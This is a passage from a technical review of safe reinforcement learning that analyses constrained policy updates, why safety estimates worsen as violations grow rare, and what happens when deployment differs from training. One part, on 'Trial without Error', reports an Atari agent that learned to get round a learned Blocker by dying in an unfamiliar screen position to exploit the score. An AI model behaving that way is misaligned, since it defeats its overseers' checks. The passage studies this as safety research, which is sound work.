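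The agent uses the pessimistic critic both to choose actions and to update its policy. Before acting, it draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes one whose estimated risk is below a threshold, or the least risky candidate if none qualifies. The policy update combines CPO's limit on policy change with a Lagrange multiplier and uses the critic to estimate the cost.

The main theorem bounds the failure probability after each update. With high probability,

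$$P(\text{failure})\le\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right),$$

where χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimation of the cost advantage. The fraction inside the brackets comes from CPO's bound. Enough pessimism should cancel it, but the proof requires more than the critic can supply. Since Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic at 1, the safest general value for ε_C is 2. To bring the bound below χ, they then need

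$$\Delta>\frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}+(1-\gamma)\zeta.$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the required overestimation is at least 28. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so advantages computed from them lie between −1 and 1, and an estimate can be too high by at most 2. Even with an overestimation of 2, the bound on the failure probability is above 2,600. The same overestimation is required for a further theorem, under which total failures grow only with the square root of the number of samples if χ shrinks over time.

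The proof also assumes that every executed action meets the risk threshold, which is (1 − γ) times the difference between χ and the latest measured failure rate. With the main experiments' values of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, this threshold never exceeds 0.0003, so the agent will often have to settle for the least risky of its 100 candidate actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They also measure the failure rate while this action check is active, so the rate may be lower than that of the policy alone.

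The experimental results are better than the theory. In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO also ended with almost no failures but took longer to get there. With χ set to 0, the agents still failed quite often at first, since an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail at least a few times. Their failure rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes.

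### Allowing for the curve in the cost

CPO's linear cost limit ignores how the cost curves between the old parameters and the new ones. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for this curvature. Let V₁ be the expected cost, shifted so that zero is the limit, and let x be the change in the policy's parameters. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, maximizes the estimated gain in reward minus ‖x‖²/(2h), subject to

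$$\alpha h V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}x+\frac{1}{2h}\lVert x\rVert^2\le0.$$

The constant h sets the step size, and αh is less than 1. If the gradient of V₁ changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and h is less than 1/L, then the cost after the update satisfies

$$V_1^{\text{new}}\le V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}x+\frac{L}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\le(1-\alpha h)V_1.$$

A safe policy has V₁ ≤ 0, so its successor is safe too. The successor's cost may approach the limit but cannot exceed it, so a user can stop training at any time and have a safe policy.

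In practice, the algorithm estimates V₁ and the gradients from all the episodes of the current policy, without a filter. Mestres and colleagues prove that with enough episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2p, for any chosen p. The required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. This number also depends on the estimates themselves, so the designer must collect data, check whether there are enough episodes, and collect more if there aren't. A bound for a fixed number of episodes does not strictly cover this repeated checking.

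Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on two simulated vehicles, one that could move in any direction and one that had to steer. Each had to reach a target among five obstacles. The table gives the average return over the last 100 updates and the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit.

| Method | Free movement: return | Free movement: safe policies | Steering: return | Steering: safe policies |
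|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, starting price 0 | −53.0 | 26.7% | −60.5 | 2.2% |
| Lagrangian, starting price 4 | −55.5 | 85.4% | −60.7 | 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 | 99.88% | −61.5 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 | 99.96% | −48.0 | 99.83% |

The steering vehicle usually started with an unsafe policy, so the first updates also tested recovery from unsafe behavior. RL-SGF was slightly safer than CPO, and its clearest advantage in this task was a higher return. However, CPO was simplified by replacing H with the identity matrix. RL-SGF also used a lot of data: 100 episodes for each of 1,500 updates in the easier task, and 200 for each of 4,000 in the harder one. Far fewer might have been enough, since with 10 episodes per update in the easier task, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe.

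The safety guarantee in these results is weak. The cost function guarantees a collision-free episode with probability at least 1 − βT, where T is the number of steps and β is a design parameter. In the easier task, T = 50 and β = 0.01, so this lower bound is only 50%. The harder task used β = 0.05, which gives a bound of −150% and therefore no guarantee.

### Removing the conflict between reward and risk

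The cone-constrained method of Hao and colleagues has no budget. Each update should raise the reward and lower the risk at once. Their measure of risk, averaged over starting states, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when violations are more severe or come sooner. Let g_r be the direction that increases reward fastest and g_s the direction that reduces risk fastest. If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

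$$g_r^{+}=g_r-\frac{g_r^{\top}g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s,\qquad g_s^{+}=g_s-\frac{g_s^{\top}g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

It then moves along the sum of the two corrected directions, weighted to have equal length. All sums of the two directions with positive weights form the cone that the method is named after.

For example, let g_r = (2, 0) and g_s = (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to g_s, so a small step along it would not reduce the risk. The corrected directions are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their weighted sum is about (0.41, 1), which makes an acute angle with both original directions. A small step along it therefore increases the reward and reduces the risk.

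Hao and colleagues prove that this works for any conflict angle below 180°, as long as the step size is below 1/(2L) for both objectives, where L again limits how fast the gradient changes. If the risk gradient also stays large until the risk is near its minimum, the policy reaches near-minimal risk in a finite number of updates and stays there. The proofs assume exact gradients and a deterministic environment.

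For the two-route robot, reward and safety are completely opposed, because anything that makes the shortcut more likely increases both reward and risk. The corrected directions are then zero, and the algorithm follows g_s alone. The robot always ends up taking the detour, for a reward of 5 instead of 7. The method therefore suits constraints that must hold at every step better than it suits a cost budget.

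The algorithm is also as vulnerable to filtered data as a Lagrangian method. If the risk critic were trained only on violation-free episodes, it would learn to predict zero risk everywhere, g_s would vanish, and the algorithm would update the policy using g_r alone.

In the braking task, Hao and colleagues tested each trained policy from 15 starting states. Their method always stopped in time, and its driving cost, which penalizes hard braking and speed, averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum. Three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, failed from at least one starting state. The next table gives the share of episodes with a violation and the return in four navigation tasks, averaged over five training runs.

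| Robot | Cone-constrained | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9% / 23.7 | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.5% / 19.3 |
| Car | 0.5% / 28.6 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 48.5% / 25.8 |
| Four-legged | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 3.3% / 21.9 |
| Race car | 4.5% / 13.9 | 26.1% / 17.7 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

The cone-constrained policies had far fewer violations and usually gave up little or no return. Part of this gap arises because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are designed only to keep the cost within budget, not to reduce it further. Projection alone probably does not explain the rest, because PCRPO, an earlier method that also projects conflicting gradients, still had violations in 42.8% of the point robot's episodes. The new risk measure may matter more than the projection.

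## Why safety estimates worsen as violations become rare

Constrained updates need accurate estimates of future violations. Even without a data filter, the evidence for those estimates becomes scarcer during training because a safer policy produces fewer violations.

Suppose a policy violates the constraint in a fraction p of its runs, and the designers estimate p from K runs. The standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is

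$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pK}}.$$

With 100 runs, the relative standard error of the estimated violation probability is 30% for a policy that violates the constraint in one run out of ten, and 316% for one that violates it in one run out of a thousand. In the second case, there is a 90% chance that the 100 runs contain no violations and the estimate is zero. The absolute error shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3, so a cost budget of 0.05 would be easy to check. A constraint that must hold at every step is harder to check, because the agent has to distinguish a 0.1% risk from no risk.

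Earlier papers dealt with this problem. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a failure predictor on data from less robust agents because they fail more often. Its searches then found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a "notorious paradox" in which an agent needs many dangerous samples to learn to avoid danger.

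Separate buffers, such as those used by Ju and colleagues and in intrinsic fear, only preserve old violations, which may be weak evidence of how the current policy could fail.

As an agent becomes safer, it has fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. They contrast it with rare rewards, which an agent finds more often as it improves, giving it more to learn from.

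### The constraint decay function

Yang and colleagues analyse an estimate called the constraint decay function:

$$F^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{N}\mid s_0=s\big],$$

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. If no violation ever occurs, N is infinite and γ^N is 0. The function is therefore 0 if the policy is certain to stay safe and approaches 1 as a certain violation comes closer. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same function for systems without randomness, where no average is needed.

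With γ = 0.99, the value for the driver who brakes 30 m from the wall is 0.58 at 100 m, 55 steps before the crash, and 0.82 at 30 m, 20 steps before it. If half of all drivers braked in time at 60 m and the other half crashed 35 steps later, the value at 60 m would be 0.35.

An agent can learn the function from single transitions because it satisfies

$$F^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma F^\pi(s')\big],$$

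where c(s) is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere. The theorems concern a simpler estimate, F̂, which starts K independent episodes from the same state and averages γ^N over them.

### Two theorems on the estimation error

The first theorem bounds the average error of this estimate relative to the true value. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of N. If both are finite, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\hat F^\pi(s)-F^\pi(s)}{F^\pi(s)}\right|\right]\le\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

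The proof compares both the estimate and the true value with γ raised to an average number of steps, and uses Taylor expansions to bound the differences. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 20 give

$$0.020+0.067\approx0.09.$$

For a safer policy with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, the bound is

$$0.10+20.6\approx21.$$

Almost all of the increase is in the second term, where σ² grows 25-fold and the denominator γ^μ shrinks about 12-fold, from 0.61 to 0.05.

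A longer mean does not have to come with a larger spread, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the spread grows too. It assumes:

1. A continuous function D measures the distance to a violation and is zero exactly in the violating states.
2. D changes by at most a fixed amount δ in one step, so the agent has to pass through every intermediate band of distances.
3. Far from a violation, the time needed to cross the first band is only weakly correlated with the time needed for the rest. Specifically, the covariance is at most half the variance of the first time.

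One policy counts as safer than another in a state if its next step is less likely to reduce D. The theorem applies to states that are far from a violation, are infeasible under both policies, and have at least a 0.5 probability of leading closer to danger under each policy. If one policy is safer in all of these states, the variance of N is at least as large under that policy as under the other.

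These conditions exclude many policies of practical interest. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes and otherwise stays safe forever has an infinite mean N, so neither theorem covers it. The second theorem also excludes policies that usually move away from danger. Both theorems compare how long policies take to fail, assuming that they eventually will. The simple calculation with p and K is less general but applies directly to policies that rarely fail.

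Most agents also learn from single transitions instead of complete episodes. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra variance also affects this kind of learning and the ordinary cost critic, but they do not derive a bound for either.

### A growing bound and a growing error

An upper bound can grow without the error growing, and a bound of 21 is too loose to be informative. The estimate F̂ is correct on average, so its overestimates and underestimates balance. Since F̂ cannot be negative, it can fall below the true value by at most that value. The average relative error is therefore at most 2 for any policy. The looser bound also stays above 20 however many episodes the designers collect, although the error approaches zero.

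Yang and colleagues illustrate their result with a random walk, for which the actual error can be calculated. An agent starts L squares from a violation and moves toward it with probability p, or away from it with probability 1 − p. For p above 0.5,

$$\mu=\frac{L}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{4p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^3}\,L.$$

The paper prints L² in the second formula, but the variance of a sum of L independent times grows with L. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion that σ increases as p falls toward 0.5. The table uses L = 10, γ = 0.99 and 100 episodes. The share of violations assumes that the agent returns to the start after each violation.

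| Chance of moving toward danger | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Violations as a share of samples | Bound on relative error | Actual relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 2% | 24% | 2.7% |
| 52% | 250 | 395 | 0.4% | about 19,500% | 8.1% |

In this example, the error rises by a factor of about 30 as the policy becomes safer, while the bound rises by a factor of more than 50,000. The comparison uses 100 complete episodes for each policy. If each policy ran for the same number of steps instead, the safest would complete only a twentieth as many episodes as the least safe, so its error would be even larger.

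Errors that average zero can still lower the estimated risk. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that an agent that minimizes a noisy cost estimate tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Similarly, maximizing a noisy reward estimate favors actions whose reward is overestimated. Cost underestimation can happen even when violations are common, but sparse data make it worse if they add noise.

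### A second policy that seeks violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to violate the constraint. This dual policy maximizes its own constraint decay function, which is higher when violations are more likely and come sooner.

The main policy collects all the data at first. Once its critic rates more than 95% of recent actions as feasible, the dual policy collects half of the samples. The total number of samples stays the same, and both policies add their samples to one replay buffer.

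Two Lagrange multipliers keep the policies close by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in both directions. Without this limit, the dual policy might find violations in places the main policy would never visit. In Yang and colleagues' plots of two navigation tasks, the main policy drives around the hazards on its way to the goal, while the dual policy drives through them.

Importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies. When the main policy's networks learn from a transition that the dual policy collected at step t, its weight is

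$$w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{dual}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

This product is used in place of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of reaching the state and choosing the action. Computing the exact ratio would require summing over every possible path to that state.

Suppose the two-route robot's main policy takes the shortcut 5% of the time and the dual policy takes it half the time. In 1,000 runs, the main policy alone would take 50 shortcuts and commit about 5 violations. If the dual policy makes half of the runs, there are 275 shortcuts and about 27 violations. Each of the dual policy's shortcuts has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so its 250 shortcuts count as 25, which restores the main policy's rate of 50 shortcuts per 1,000 runs.

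Weighting the records also loses part of the benefit of adding the dual policy. With the main policy alone, the standard error of the shortcut's estimated violation rate is 4.2 percentage points. Adding the dual policy's records reduces it to 3.1 points with the weights and 1.8 points without them. Omitting the weights would not bias this estimate, because the shortcut fails 10% of the time whichever policy chooses it. The weights matter when a neural network cannot fit every state equally well and should be most accurate in the states the main policy visits.

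In long episodes, the product can shrink to nearly zero. Yang and colleagues report that limiting the divergence largely solves this problem, but their limit of 5 per state is loose. At that limit, a typical weight would shrink by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 at every step, so the actual divergence must stay well below it for late violations to affect the estimate.

The main policy maximizes reward when its constraint decay estimate is at most 0.1 and minimizes the estimate otherwise. Yang and colleagues use this threshold instead of zero because a learned estimate is almost always slightly positive. But with their discount factor of 0.97, a state also counts as feasible when a violation is certain to happen 76 or more steps later. A state with a 10% chance of a violation at the next step counts as feasible too, so the two-route robot could always take the shortcut.

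### Results in 14 environments

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI in 14 Safety Gymnasium environments. Eight were navigation tasks for a point robot or a car, and six required simulated robots to move without exceeding a speed limit. Each method trained for two million steps with five random seeds. When results were scaled by PPO's, FDPI had the lowest average cost of the nine methods compared, and its return nearly matched the highest.

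Several of the other methods, including CPO, learn on-policy and usually need more data, so the most informative comparison is with FPI, the same algorithm without a dual policy. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode, then the return, over the last tenth of training.

| Task | FPI | FDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching a goal | 0.61 / 26.5 | 0.09 / 25.8 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 0.78 / 19.1 | 0.44 / 22.7 |
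| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 0.00 / 2,809 | 0.00 / 2,832 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 0.01 / 2,787 | 0.00 / 2,620 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 / 5,351 | 0.01 / 5,270 |

The dual policy helped most when the task was to reach a goal. The pushing result is uncertain because the standard deviation of FDPI's cost across seeds was 0.67, larger than its mean. In HalfCheetah, there were no violations left for the dual policy to remove. FPI's cost continued to spike late in training in some environments, while FDPI's stayed near zero.

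Near the end of training, violations made up less than 1% of FPI's replay buffer in nearly every environment, while FDPI's share was about ten times higher in most of them. Yang and colleagues measured the critics' errors on 100,000 states in each of four navigation tasks, calculating the true values from recorded trajectories. FDPI's errors clustered tightly around zero, while FPI's were more spread out.

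These measurements support the claim that more violating data improves the critic. They do not test the paradox directly, because no experiment measured how a single critic's error changed as its policy became safer. FPI and FDPI also learned different policies, so their critics estimated different functions.

Varying the dual policy's activation threshold provides further evidence. The table gives averages over eight environments, again scaled by PPO's results.

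| Share of feasible actions that activates the dual policy | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.923 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.938 |
| 98% | 0.007 | 0.934 |

Lowering the threshold to 90%, so that the dual policy activated earlier, reduced violations, but a threshold of 50% gave the highest cost. Nearly all of that increase came from one task, in which a car pushes a box. When the researchers raised the divergence limit from 5 to 10, the average cost rose from 0.003 to 0.060, again mostly because of this task, and the car's return in it fell almost to zero. Violations seem to be useful only if they occur near the states that the main policy visits.

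FDPI is meant for training in a simulator, where deliberate violations cause no damage. Yang and colleagues aim for a safe policy at the end of training and do not try to keep the agent safe before then. On a physical robot, the dual policy would cause real accidents, and it would become active just as the main policy had learned to avoid them.

### Creating violations in a learned model

An offline learner cannot run a second policy to collect more data, and its dataset may contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data in which a supervisor stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states look safe, although the robot's momentum would have caused a collision without the supervisor.

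PROCO learns a model of the environment from the safe data and uses it to simulate violations. A language model first writes a cost function from a description of the constraint. If a few real violations are available, at most 100 transitions, the function must mark all of them as unsafe. PROCO also has the language model rewrite the function if it marks too much or too little of the safe data as unsafe. The current policy then acts in the learned model with some added noise, and PROCO keeps only the simulated trajectories that contain a violation.

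The cost function is deliberately too strict, so that simulated trajectories reach an "unsafe" state before the model's errors build up. For the car that starts braking 30 m from the wall, the model has to predict 20 steps to reach the crash. If the cost function marks everything within 10 m of the wall as unsafe, 12 steps are enough. The drawback is that the policy also learns to avoid some safe states.

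Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with several offline algorithms and reported safety improvements of more than 400% on datasets without violations. The result depends on knowledge from outside the data, because one cannot tell from safe records alone which unrecorded states violate the constraint.

### When the buffer contains only cautious actions

A safety critic can also lack data on ordinary actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, first released in November 2025, studies a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A fixed task policy chooses actions from camera images, and a filter corrects those actions. A critic trained only on the actions of a separate, cautious safety policy learns how safe the robot can be, but not how risky it is to lift or drag the bag.

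This matters little if the filter only has to recognize danger and switch to the safety policy. A control barrier function demands more of the critic, because it compares many possible actions. In this system, a higher value Q means more safety, and the filter looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

$$Q(s,a)-\epsilon\ge\alpha\,\big(Q(s,\pi_{\text{safe}}(s))-\epsilon\big).$$

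Here ε is a small margin for learning errors, and α controls how quickly safety may decline. If the safest available action scores 0.4 above the margin and α is 0.85, the chosen action must score at least 0.34 above it. The filter can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, and an error in the critic's estimate for any of them could lead the filter to choose a dangerous action.

The correction is to fill half the buffer with trajectories from the task policy and half with trajectories from the safety policy. *FAITH* addresses the opposite gap by adding its backup policy's actions to the task policy's data. In the bag task, the arm does not have to perform the additional risky actions, because both policies act inside a learned world model. Each simulated trajectory lasts only eight steps, since the model's predictions get worse over longer periods. The world model still needed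 735 real trajectories, and its training data included labeled failures.

A second change makes the critic's values smoother. The original system learned from a classifier whose output jumped from "safe" to "failed", so most actions received similar scores until the robot was close to a spill. The new version penalizes steep changes in that output, which gives the filter earlier information about which actions are safer.

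The researchers tested the mixed buffer by giving the arm a fixed, unsafe command to lift the bag diagonally. Without a filter, the bag always spilled. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's actions, the filter made erratic corrections and the bag spilled in 20% of trials. With the mixed buffer, the filter made the arm slide the bag along the table instead of lifting it, and violations were less frequent. This comparison isolates the effect of the mixed buffer, but only ten trajectories are plotted for each method.

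A larger test used the actual task policy, which the researchers had trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran each method 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Control barrier function without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Control barrier function with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

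The increase from 38% to 80% reflects the type of filter and the smoother values, and it does not measure the effect of mixing the data. Even with zero spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%.

The mixed buffer requires a task policy that is available in advance and stays fixed while the critic trains. If the task policy were still learning, it could again take actions that the critic's data does not cover, and the buffer would need new trajectories from it.

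## What happens when the deployed setting differs from the training data

A policy can satisfy its constraint throughout training and still violate it afterwards, because deployment can differ from training in three ways. The policy's own small errors can lead it to states that the compliant data do not cover. The environment can respond differently to the same actions, for example when a road is wet. Or the designers can remove the safety filter that corrected the policy's actions.

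### How imitation errors accumulate

Suppose a policy imitates compliant trajectories of H steps and errs with probability at most ε at each step, as long as it stays in states like those in the data. The first error then happens at step t with a probability of at most ε. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back, so that step and all the later ones go wrong, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Adding up over t gives

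$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong steps}]\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make the first error, and the other from the number of steps that error can spoil. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived this quadratic growth, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learner can avoid it in some environments. In a state that no demonstration visited, the learner has no information about what the expert would do and has to act arbitrarily.

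The growth is much slower if the policy can recover. Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance per step of making an error that takes it off course, and then a fixed chance of returning at each later step. The table gives the expected number of steps off course.

| Chance of returning, per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 18.8 | 70.5 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

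Without recovery, doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples the time off course. With recovery, it roughly doubles it.

Filtering for compliance can delete the data that show how to recover from a violation. Suppose leaving the lane has a cost of 1, and a driver drifts over the line and steers back. A trajectory rule with a threshold of zero deletes the whole episode. A one-step rule deletes the steps outside the lane, where the driver starts to steer back. Either way, a policy that imitates the remaining records has no example of what to do outside the lane.

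Even unfiltered demonstrations contain few failures and corrections, so some researchers add them on purpose. In *RaC* (2025), people demonstrate recovery to a robot as a separate skill, alongside full demonstrations of the task. *PGDG* (2026) generates recovery trajectories around a single demonstration and keeps those that a physics simulation confirms.

DAgger, an older remedy, repeats a loop described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026): run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each state it visited, add the answers to the training data and train again. This provides corrections for the states the policy reaches, but an imperfect policy has to act to reach them, which can be unsafe. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which introduced DAgger, tested it in a racing game and in *Super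 Mario Bros.*, so crashes caused no physical harm.

With such corrections, the bound on the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to H, but it doesn't measure how much reward each mistake loses. If a car passes its last braking point, no later action can undo that one mistake. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports that, in the worst case, the loss of reward still grows with H² even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

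The problem can be worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with episode length, even in an environment that is stable on its own, because an imperfect policy can respond to a deviation by enlarging it. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, it would be 131 times as large after 100 steps. Training on expert data that covers the surrounding states well prevents this growth.

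These are worst cases, and results depend on the choice of method. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) mentions a result in which a different training loss removes the harmful dependence on episode length. It also lists an easy way to get better coverage by adding noise while the expert is demonstrating, so that the expert has to correct for it.

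### When the world responds differently

A policy can also fail in states that the training data covers well. Suppose it imitates drivers who brake fully 45 m from the wall. On a dry road, the car stops with 5 m to spare. On a wet road, where it needs 50 m, it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. The data includes both the state at 45 m and the braking action, but it was recorded on a dry road. The feasibility label for that state is also wrong on the wet road.

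In October 2026, Ju and colleagues tested a simulated Unitree Go2 walking robot in conditions that differed from its training. They had trained it on flat ground while varying its masses, joints, sensor noise and control delays. In the tests, they added strong random noise to its actions or applied pushes twice the usual size, on both flat and uneven ground, and varied how often these disturbances occurred.

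The safety critic is an ensemble of five networks trained on data from the safe and unsafe buffers. The system averages the lowest 40% of their predictions, here the lowest two. If the five networks put the chance of staying upright at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the plain average is 0.75, but the system uses 0.50. These numbers work better as safety scores than as probabilities, because the training batches oversample unsafe records without correcting for it.

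When the score falls too fast, a safety layer changes the proposed action u₀ to

$$u=u_0+\frac{\max\{0,\;c-a^{\top}u_0\}}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\;a.$$

The vector a is the direction in which a change of action raises the score fastest, c is the level that the safety condition requires, and σ measures how much the five networks disagree. Disagreement usually lowers the pessimistic score, which makes a correction more likely, but it also makes the correction smaller. With λ = 1,000, as in the experiments, this reduction in size is tiny unless the networks predict that the action has little effect.

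Ju and colleagues compared this system with PPO alone and with PPO plus a neural control barrier function, a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. They plot the success rates without giving exact values, but the order is clear:

| Disturbance | PPO alone | With one-step filter | With the new critic and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | Collapsed even when noise was rare | Much higher success | Highest, especially with frequent noise |
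| Pushes | Steepest decline | Better than PPO alone | Highest throughout |

The gaps were larger on uneven ground. The ablation tested horizons of 1, 10 and 25 steps, and 25 worked best. The filter made the robot more robust than PPO alone at every horizon, but with a horizon of 1, its success rate fell under stronger disturbances. The published list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value the main comparison used.

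Another test replaced the critic with one modelled on SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor that labels fixed parts of each episode as safe or unsafe. Under pushes on flat ground, Ju and colleagues' critic gave its warning 30 steps before a fall on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall-style critic. On uneven ground, the averages were 25 and 17 steps. Their critic also missed fewer falls but raised more false alarms, and neither critic classified more than 62% of episodes correctly.

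None of these experiments isolates the effect of using two buffers. The same critic was never trained on a single mixed buffer, and the SafeFall comparison changes the labels, the loss and the ensemble at once. Ju and colleagues argue that the unsafe buffer keeps rare falls from being forgotten and so helps under new conditions. This is plausible, but their results support only the system as a whole.

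One comparison, between two versions of the filter, bears directly on changed dynamics. The alternative version used the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, it sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the real next state was almost perfectly safe, and then corrected the robot unnecessarily. The main version, which learns the effect of each action from recorded transitions, coped better with pushes but worse with very frequent action noise.

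### When the overseer stops blocking

The theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance assumes that the same filter stays on at deployment. An early experiment shows what can happen if it doesn't. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action. In *Pong*, for example, they counted moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. They then used the person's decisions to train a "Blocker", a neural network that took over the blocking for the rest of training. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action.

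With the Blocker on, the agents had no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. The comparison agents also started under a human overseer, but afterwards received only the penalty, with no blocking. They mostly avoided catastrophes but never eliminated them, even though the penalty in *Pong* was larger than anything an agent could gain in an episode.

To find the reason, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained *Pong* agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker then prevented. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities. The table gives attempts per episode.

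| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness cannot be the main cause, since the agent without it made the most attempts while learning. The updates were responsible. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton and colleagues found the same forgetting in agents whose replay buffers no longer contained catastrophes. This suggests stopping the policy's training before removing the overseer, though that would not help the policy in states it has never seen.

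The Blocker also failed in unfamiliar states. In *Road Runner*, the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented most deaths, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there, in a position unlike those in the Blocker's training data. Correcting mislabelled frames and retraining the Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

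Collecting more labels takes much longer once an agent is careful. The *Pong* Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was an example, and the person labelling them spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so labelling took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the danger, only one observation in 100,000 would have been an example, and labelling would have taken 110 days.

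### Teaching the policy what the filter would do

Designers can explicitly train a policy to act as it would under the safety filter, rather than hope that it learns to. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin did this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (November 2026) for teams of robots that must cross a shared space. They dropped the filter to save computing time. The filter has to consider every pair of robots together, which took 16.9 milliseconds per step for twenty robots, whereas each robot can run its own policy in 0.6 milliseconds.

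Training with the filter on causes two problems. The filter makes dangerous proposed actions harmless, so a critic can overvalue them, and it keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the buffer contains almost none. To avoid the first problem, Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions the robots executed and never evaluates an action missing from the buffer. The policy then imitates the executed actions, with more weight on the better ones.

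For the second gap, they invent the missing states. At every update, the program draws 256 arrangements of robots:

1. About 40% place robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, moving toward it.
2. Another 30% come from the buffer unchanged.
3. The remaining 30% are buffer states with random changes.

In each arrangement, a simple controller proposes an action that moves toward the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. The advantage over DAgger is that no robot has to enter a dangerous state.

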